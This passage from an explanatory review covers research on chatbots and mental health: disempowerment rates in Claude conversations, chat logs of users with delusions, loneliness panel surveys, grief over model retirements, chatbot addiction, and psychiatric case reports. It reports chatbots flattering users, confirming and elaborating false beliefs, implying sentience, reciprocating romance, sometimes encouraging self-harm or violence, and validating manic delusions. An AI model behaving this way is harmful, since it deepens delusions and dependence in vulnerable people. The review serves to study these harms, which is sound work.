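The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A single rate for the whole service is therefore a poor guide to the rate among people who mainly ask for personal advice.

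Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, a user presented a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a more elaborate version. This resembles the feedback loop in Chandra and colleagues' model, where a chatbot supports whatever opinion the user just voiced. In cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent them and then regretted it, saying in effect that the words weren't theirs.

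The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of each condition, as did the evidence that it had happened. Ruth, who panicked when her assistant went down for an afternoon, would meet the definition of moderate dependence. But during the outage she could not have told the assistant she was panicking, so the classifier could detect it only if she mentioned it later.

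Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual disempowerment a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The figures probably do undercount regret, but the classifier could also have inflated them by mistaking fiction or a joke for a sincere belief. The figures are best read as rough estimates for one service in one week.

### A rising trend and favourable ratings

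Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over time using conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose but stayed below 10%, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

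The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause. Personal topics became more common during the year, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics.

The trend may also reflect a change in which conversations people rated. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates the errors, those complaints disappear and the same 20 conversations are among 600, so their share rises from 2% to 3.3% although nobody is worse off. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude became more harmful, though it is a good reason to keep measuring.

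Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. This pattern held across topics, so it does not arise merely because people who ask for personal advice give higher ratings than programmers. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when there was evidence, often an expression of regret, that their actions or value judgements had been distorted. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore miss delusions that users still believed, even while detecting actions they regretted, such as sending a text message.

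These ratings show that users liked the conversations, but not whether they would have preferred them to more careful replies. Sharma and colleagues looked at this more directly using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude generate up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. Training with this reward model would probably not have made the problem much worse, at least on these prompts, but it would not have fixed it either.

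### Inside the chats of 19 people with delusions

Large studies can estimate how common a behaviour is, but they show little about how a serious case develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. Many came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. About half of the chats involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

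The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The typical conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One person exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day. If half of those came from the chatbot, this person received about five times as many replies a day as Ruth. No trial or simulated conversation in the earlier sections involved nearly this much use.

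The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them. It flagged signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The records don't show whether romance kept people talking or whether people who already wanted long conversations were more likely to become romantic.

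The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. According to the paper's summary of its findings, the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, though another passage gives 17%.

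The researchers checked Gemini's labels on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each behaviour. Gemini found the behaviour in 49 of them, but human raters found it in only 25. If this sample is typical, the percentages for the chatbots' behaviour are on average about twice what human raters would report, although Gemini's accuracy varied greatly between behaviours. But two researchers read every message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent, so the counts of 69 and 82 include only confirmed cases.

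Moore and colleagues excluded records that showed no sign of delusions, so delusions were unsurprisingly common in the rest. Their study is good evidence that chatbots repeatedly encouraged delusions in people who were harmed, but it can't show how many users have such conversations or whether the chatbots' behaviour caused the delusions.

### How rare the most serious cases are

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of serious problems in a given week. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, an article on the Australian Psychological Society's website, multiplies two of these percentages by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The table does the same for all three and adds how many such users would be expected in an A/B test of 10,000 users.

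| Sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | Among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. OpenAI described the estimates as an initial analysis that might change materially. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), a repost of an article from the health news site STAT, still cited them in April 2026 and warned of greater risks as more people talk to chatbots aloud.

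These percentages don't estimate how much harm ChatGPT causes. Any service with 800 million users will have many who were already suicidal or psychotic, and talking to it may have helped some of them. Weekly figures also don't show how long a problem lasts. If the same people showed heightened attachment every week, 0.15% of users would be affected over a year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. If different people did so each week, 7.8% would be affected, which would suggest short episodes in a much larger group.

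An ordinary A/B test can also miss serious harm because so few users are affected. With 15 expected cases in 10,000 people, chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 23. If a new model doubled the share of users with heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.30%, a test would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the formula used for Daniel's assistant. If the share rose by only a third, to 0.20%, it would need about 110,000 in each group. That would be a huge trial for a university, but two groups of that size would be less than 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Developers can therefore run large enough tests if they choose to measure heightened attachment.

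### Why false alarms matter when cases are rare

The calculation above assumes that the developer can identify every affected user without flagging anyone else. OpenAI compares this task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users have become unhealthily attached to a chatbot. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

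- correctly flagged: 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350
- wrongly flagged: 0.005 × 998,500 ≈ 4,990

The classifier correctly classifies 99.5% of unaffected users, yet nearly four in five of the people it flags are unaffected. It would estimate the share of attached users at 0.63%, more than four times the true figure. If it wrongly flagged 0.15% of unaffected users, it would produce an estimate of 0.15% even if no users were attached.

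False alarms also make changes harder to detect. If a new model doubled the true rate from 0.15% to 0.30%, the measured rate would rise only from 0.63% to 0.77%. The A/B test would then need about 61,000 people in each group instead of 16,000.

A developer can make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more people who need help. It can also have people check the flagged messages, as Moore and colleagues did. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that Gemini had labelled as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had labelled as violent. Without that check, they would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than 60%. But the check requires someone to read very private messages, which the privacy rules in the larger studies are meant to prevent. As a compromise, trained staff could read a small random sample from users who have agreed to it, then use the error rates to correct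 the overall estimate.

Such a correction works for estimating a rate, but not for deciding what to do about a particular person. If a developer offered a crisis line to everyone the hypothetical classifier flagged, most would not need it, but the offer would do them little harm. Restricting the accounts of everyone flagged would be much harder to justify.

### What the records leave out

None of these studies has the comparison group needed to show that a chatbot caused harm. DelusionEval and the study of 19 people with delusions both lack a group of heavy users who were not harmed. If GPT-4o flattered unharmed heavy users equally often, flattery alone could not explain why the 19 were harmed. Flattery might still be dangerous for people with some other vulnerability, which researchers could look for by comparing the two groups' histories before they started using chatbots.

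The records also contain only what a person types or says to the chatbot. Someone who stops mentioning her sister may have stopped speaking to her, or may have made up with her and no longer need advice. Phang and colleagues note that OpenAI did not collect basic information such as users' gender, which limited what the study could adjust for. Mitchell and colleagues call for records of conversations paired with measurements of the people in them. OpenAI's survey partly did this, but it took place only once. Asking the same consenting users about their sleep, friendships and mood every few months would show whether changes in their chats came before changes in their lives.

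OpenAI and Anthropic have published the instructions for their classifiers, so independent researchers can apply the same definitions to other conversations, but they can't check the companies' results on the original ones without the companies' help. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases and of borderline ones in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases could give researchers the comparison they now lack for the harmful ones, and might reveal early warning signs.

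Until then, outside researchers depend mostly on people who volunteer their chats, and those people usually know that something went wrong. In the Claude study, most users who acted on a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. Such users have no reason to join a support group or send their chats to a researcher.

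## Surveys over time and reactions when a chatbot changes

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions every few months. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Participants used chatbots as much or as little as they liked, so the study is closer to ordinary life than the four-week trials.

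### Does loneliness come before chatbot use or after it?

Participants could answer four surveys over the year. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt, and included a broader measure of social connection. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially in any given period. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so most of these people may not have had anything like an AI companion.

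If lonely people use chatbots more in a single survey, nobody can tell which came first. Repeated surveys let researchers check whether each predicts later changes in the other. A simple version of such an analysis uses two equations:

isolation in four months = a × isolation now + b × use now

use in four months = c × use now + d × isolation now

Among people who are equally isolated now, b measures how much more isolated the heavier chatbot users are four months later. In the opposite direction, d measures how much more isolated people go on to use chatbots, compared with equally heavy users who feel less isolated.

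Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use and emotional isolation, measured with a single question, each predicted the other over time. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

Links in both directions between isolation and chatbot use suggest a vicious circle, but its importance depends on how strong the links are. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in either isolation or use raises the other by 0.1 standard deviations four months later. A rise of one standard deviation in isolation would then increase chatbot use, which would add 0.01 standard deviations to isolation after eight months, too little for anyone to notice.

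As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, something else could also cause both the increase in chatbot use and the loss of social connection. The surveys asked about major life events for this reason. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, so they are an unlikely explanation. Gradual changes, such as worsening depression, are harder to rule out. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

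### Why the two measures may disagree

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a general sense of social connection is part of how people see themselves and changes slowly, while feelings of isolation can shift within months. If so, both results could be right, and a longer study might find an effect on connection too.

Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person's true isolation stays constant and chatbots have no effect on it, but more isolated people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3). A single question measures isolation only roughly, so people's answers in two surveys have a correlation of 0.6. Among people who give the same answer in the first survey, heavier users are on average more isolated than lighter users, so they tend to give higher answers in the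 second. The analysis would estimate b at about 0.10 standard deviations when the true effect is zero. With a broader measure, with a correlation of 0.9 between surveys, the false effect would be only about 0.03.

Comparing each person only with their own average over the year would remove the error in this example, but it would not fully work if people's true isolation rose and fell over months. Repeating the study with several questions about emotional isolation would be a better check. The effect should remain if Dunn is right and shrink if the single question was the problem.

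Other evidence points weakly in the same direction as the results from the single question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to study people who had started using the companion app Replika. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the study compared the language of nearly 2,000 users in the year before they first mentioned Replika with the year after, and with the language of similar people. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The comparison group helps to rule out trends that affected everyone on Reddit, but not the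 possibility that people install a companion app just as their lives are getting worse.

An experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science avoids this problem. Researchers including Folk and Dunn randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. A chatbot might therefore make people lonelier mainly by taking time they would have spent with others. It can also encourage contact with others. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who practised a difficult conversation with an AI system were more likely to then have it with the real person.

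### When the companion changes overnight

When a developer updates its chatbot, millions of people get the change on a date that none of them chose. This is a natural experiment. Users' private lives do not all change on the same day, so a sudden shift in how users feel is unlikely to come from their private lives.

In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two chatbot updates. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the results. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

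The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update:

| Product | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Mental health mentioned in posts about loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else".

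The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the change in the forums. The number of people who were upset is much less certain, because unhappy users post more. If a forum had 1,000 posts before the Replika update and 130 were negative, about 400 additional negative posts would raise the negative share from 13% to 38%. A hundred people could write those in a month by posting four times each. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users are not representative and that the study detected words such as "depressed", not clinical depression. Some users who wrote such words may have been depressed before the update.

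Users reacted more strongly to the change in Replika than to GPT-5, which fits Replika's focus on intimate relationships. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika changed without warning. But the products and their users differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the notice helped.

Some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

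### The protests over GPT-4o

Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the campaign that began when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others saw it as a unique companion. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Some users had named the model or called it a friend.

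Lai found that the removal of choice was a key trigger for the protest. OpenAI had cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, then later backed down and made the model available again. People who relied on the model for work and people who confided in it can both object to having no say, so a large protest does not necessarily mean that emotional dependence is widespread.

OpenAI ended the reprieve in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o. Four people with AI companions told Semafor at the time, for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, that some users were mourning the model. OpenAI said it had built the warmth people liked into its newer models, but they do not talk in quite the same way. One 45-year-old single mother, who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion, was working with a human therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

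Some people try to protect a companion from such changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants found that updates could disrupt a companion's behaviour, and some wrote instructions to preserve its personality. If these instructions work, they may also undo part of what the developer meant to fix.

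### When a safer model hurts its users

In the tests described earlier, GPT-4o gave far more delusional replies than OpenAI's newer models, so there was a good case for replacing it. But the people most upset by its removal had often grown attached to the warmth and agreement that made it risky. Removing a harmful behaviour can therefore hurt the users that the change is meant to protect.

Correcting a chatbot's behaviour is probably harder on users the longer they have had to become attached to it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update of April 2025 within a week, when few people could have formed a bond with that version. By August, some had been talking to GPT-4o for a year or more. Developers therefore have a reason to find such behaviour early, even if they are confident they could remove it later.

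Letting attached users keep the old model would restore the choice that Lai found they wanted, but it would also leave the riskier model with the users most attached to it. A developer could reduce the model's warmth a little each month so that no single update felt like a loss, but this would change someone's companion in a way designed to escape notice. Making the new model equally warm would avoid the grief, but it may rebuild the same attachment before that model is retired too. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models, moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth.

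None of these options is clearly best, and nobody seems to have compared them. To do so, a developer retiring a model could randomly choose some users to switch immediately and others to have both versions for a month, then ask all of them about their sleep and mood.

De Freitas is concerned that attachment to an AI system leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions, but he does not regard attachment as a problem in itself, because it can give them a sense of security. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly lists vulnerability to a product's closure as a potentially harmful trait, alongside the relationship's lack of a natural end. On this view, a companion whose replies pass every test can still expose its user to loss if the company closes it.

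### Trust after a product change

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) helps explain why an update can damage trust. In the study, 24 adults who used AI at least weekly for emotional support kept diaries for two weeks and were then interviewed. They came to trust the AI partly because personalisation made it familiar and partly because they felt in control of the conversation. An update can take away both by ending the familiar replies and showing users that the company had control they thought was theirs.

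Whether this counts as trust erosion depends on what she trusted. If she relied on the assistant for sensible advice and the new version is just as sensible, she may lose trust that was warranted. If she believed that her companion would always be there, the update corrected a mistaken belief, however painfully. The Reddit studies can't distinguish these cases because they measured sentiment, not trust. Volpato and colleagues measured trust in detail but did not study an update. To find out how much warranted trust people lose, researchers would have to ask the same users, before and after an assistant changes, what they trust it to do.

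### What dependence feels like

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. One user repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Another had cried over the hours spent on something imaginary, but kept going because it felt good, and ended up lonely again. Two people trying to stop dreamed that they had relapsed.

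The researchers attribute this pull to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which a chatbot gives people exactly what they want for almost no effort. They sorted most of the entries into three types. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in fictional worlds, often to escape their own lives. In another 86, people treated the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Only 13 described compulsively asking one question after another.

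Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common was salience, meaning that the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts (55% of the 197), followed by conflict with work, study or other activities (32%). People also reported relapse (23%) and withdrawal, meaning distress when they could not use the chatbot (19%). Some described changes in mental ability (12%), including declining writing skill in several cases.

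Such accounts are good evidence that some people find chatbot use hard to control and suffer as a result. They can't show how common this is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for "addiction" and related words. Cohen adds in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that the study included only the top three comments on each post, so popular views may be overrepresented. People who are content with their companions, or too absorbed to worry, would also rarely appear.

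The entries suggest that people may need different kinds of help. Users absorbed in roleplay often did better when they turned to writing, drawing or games, while those attached to a companion tended to do better when they put effort into relationships with people. Users chose these remedies themselves, so the more motivated may have recovered without them.

Some of what keeps people using a chatbot may lie outside the conversation. When users tried to delete a Character.AI account, the app warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". A policy check of the model's replies would not cover that message because it was part of the app's interface.

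### Signs of overreliance in donated conversations

Nguyen and colleagues looked for similar problems in conversations from Character.AI and Replika. They count turning to an AI system for comfort as emotional overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy, regardless of how much the user does it. This is close to the emotional dependence described in earlier sections.

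The researchers analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adults, after removing those that were only fictional roleplay. Human annotators found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and signs of actual harm in 12 (10.5%). They labelled harm separately from overreliance so that the researchers could check whether the two occurred together. Some behaviours often occurred alongside harm, but none reliably indicated it. How they combined with other factors, such as distress or a lack of alternative support, mattered more.

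The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only 9.8% of users' messages showed such behaviour. If these messages occurred at random, a conversation with ten user messages would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one. A single such message in a long conversation is weak evidence of a problem, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend that safeguards respond to recurring patterns.

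Few of the records seem to show long-term use. Among the 63 participants whose chats had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but half covered less than about two and a half hours. A few very long histories raised the average.

### Attachment, dependence or addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether to call these experiences addiction. Shen and colleagues argue that the symptoms match an established model of behavioural addiction, and they found five of its six components in their data. The missing one is tolerance, which means needing more of an activity to get the same effect, although Nguyen and colleagues cite another study that did report it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives to call it addiction.

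A Reddit post doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 proposes nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. The 197 entries that mentioned symptoms averaged fewer than two each. People don't list every symptom when they post, so some of the posters might well meet a comparable standard, but nobody has examined them.

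Questionnaires may also mismeasure dependence. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed research on problematic AI use and found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three treated it as emotional attachment. The other five used frameworks from addiction research, even though they were studying things related to attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales based on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, while scales that focus on strong attachment may not measure dependence at all.

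Ruth panics when her assistant goes down for an afternoon. A programmer with a deadline might panic too, and both would agree with a survey statement such as "I feel anxious when I can't use it". The programmer would be fine with any other assistant that wrote good code. Ruth may likewise depend on what her assistant does for her, in which case she would be fine with any other that listened. If she would accept only this one, she is attached to it, and that attachment need not harm her while the assistant remains available.

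*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for lasting distress or disruption that comes from being unable to adapt when one particular AI relationship changes. It presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome, and distinguishes it from an understandable response to loss, such as being sad for a week after a model is retired.

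The evidence for any of these labels is still limited. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) separated 22 empirical studies from conceptual and measurement papers, and judged the evidence to be weaker in 16 of them and moderate in six. One person made all these judgements, and the review was not systematic, but Dagnino and colleagues also describe the field as fragmented and call for more longitudinal and experimental work.

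A planned model retirement could help researchers separate the conditions. They could survey users some months before, then offer them an equally capable replacement and follow them for a year. People who depended on the assistant's functions should soon adapt. Those attached to the old model would probably grieve and then recover, as people usually do after a loss. If some still couldn't work or sleep months later, or kept using the replacement compulsively despite wanting to stop, that would be better evidence of a disorder than posts written in the week of the change.

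## Clinical case reports and court cases

A case report is a clinician's published account of one patient's history, symptoms, treatment and outcome. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs give their account of what happened and why they blame the defendant. Neither has a comparison group, and a court may never test what a complaint alleges. But psychosis (losing touch with reality) and suicide are too rare and too serious for randomised trials, so much of the evidence about them comes from individual cases.

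Doctors can examine a patient and ask the family about earlier illness, sleep and drugs, though they often see little of what the chatbot wrote. Plaintiffs' lawyers may have read months of messages, but they quote the ones that help their case.

### Patients who developed delusions

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant for them, but she had never been psychotic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him. But over another sleepless night, it listed online traces of his life, said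 that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

She entered a psychiatric hospital hours later, recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after a flight and too little sleep, the delusions returned and she spent three more days in hospital. By then ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

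The relapse is evidence against the chatbot being the main cause. Sleep loss and the stimulant preceded both episodes, and Pierre and colleagues note that the second arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science (*Diagnostic dilemma*) that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Her first episode also developed within a few days after she started using the chatbot, so it is poor evidence of harm that builds up over months. It is a better example of untested behaviour, because OpenAI released GPT-4o long before it had tests for replies to people with signs of delusions.

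*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and draws on a full transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. It also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and, when he asked about mania, that he was not broken but expanding. In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, citing advice from a chatbot.

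His doctors detained him and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks in hospital and recovered during a later six-week stay, most of it without medication. Nobody can tell how much the ban helped, because he also stopped taking drugs, slept more and had treatment. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness, but advice to refuse treatment could have kept him ill for longer whatever the cause. A tester could find that problem without long-term research by writing a prompt about a prescribed antipsychotic and reading the reply. The release checks apparently did not cover this behaviour either.

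Other causes are harder to find in the case of a Danish student in his twenties. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs, and slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT validated these ideas and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him. He kept writing to ChatGPT while he was in hospital.

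Three months after leaving hospital he was largely his usual self, and after seven he had no symptoms and a full-time job, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. The doctors learned how much ChatGPT had been involved only because he later contacted a journalist. His psychiatrists have read the messages and agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. One case cannot establish that, because he was also finishing a thesis while both his parents were seriously ill, and many people have their first episode of mania in their twenties. Still, his case is better evidence of gradual harm than the other two, because the delusions grew over weeks of conversation and neither drugs nor lost sleep can explain them.

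A chatbot may contribute to a user's illness without flattering them. One woman in her early forties began using an AI storytelling service to practise English, and within six months was spending eight to ten hours a day on it. She knew the characters were fictional until a few days before she was seriously injured obeying voices that resembled theirs. Most instalments of such a story would probably pass a policy check, so if the service contributed to her illness, the harm built up over many instalments.

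Physical illness or existing psychosis can make it hard to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a patient's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, so doctors investigated physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already in treatment for psychosis who improved little over six weeks while spending more and more evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot may have held back his recovery, or he may have turned to it because he was still unwell.

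### Searching health records

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports how often doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee recorded such cases. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened a psychosis. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and brought on symptoms in three who were previously healthy. One case fitted none of these categories.

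Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients whose notes mentioned harmless uses of AI. This suggests people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Of the 28, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment, including at least 13 of the 17, so a first episode does not mean a patient had been well before.

The true number of cases could be much higher, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure includes people whom ChatGPT did not make worse. Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is only weak evidence against the model, because 23 of the study's 40 months came after the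 release and chatbots became far more popular in that period.

A Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most often delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. It also found 32 whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition. Neither number is a reliable count, because patients have little reason to mention a chatbot that causes no trouble.

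### Worsening an illness or starting one

Psychiatrists disagree more about whether chatbots can start delusions than about whether they can reinforce them. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", according to his university (UCSF, 2026), and his term leaves the cause open. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that the term is not an established diagnosis and argues that the evidence so far cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

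In the Vanderbilt records, amplified symptoms outnumbered new illness by six to one, which supports the view that chatbots mostly worsen existing illness. Pierre and colleagues add that people the media describe as previously healthy may have had an unnoticed disorder. Delusions have also long incorporated new technology, including radio and television, so someone with a delusion about ChatGPT might otherwise have had one about something else.

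But a chatbot, unlike a television, replies to its user. Pierre and colleagues conclude from their patient's messages that ChatGPT helped to form her delusions, and they think a chatbot could induce delusions in someone with no clear tendency towards them. The mechanism would resemble the belief model described earlier, in which a user mistakes her own opinion for evidence when the chatbot repeats it. The Danish student is the best published example of someone with no clear tendency towards delusions, though his doctors may have missed a vulnerability that had never caused him problems.

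The woman who looked for her brother described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking, which many people have without ever becoming psychotic. If a chatbot turned that tendency into a delusion, psychiatrists could disagree about whether it had exposed a weakness or caused an illness, depending on what they count as existing illness. It is more useful for a developer to ask whether she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

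Researchers usually treat lost sleep as a rival explanation for harm, but conversations with a chatbot can themselves keep someone awake. Morrin and colleagues think people can deteriorate through compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from others even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. If chatbot use causes the lost sleep, researchers who adjust for sleep would remove part of the harm they are trying to measure.

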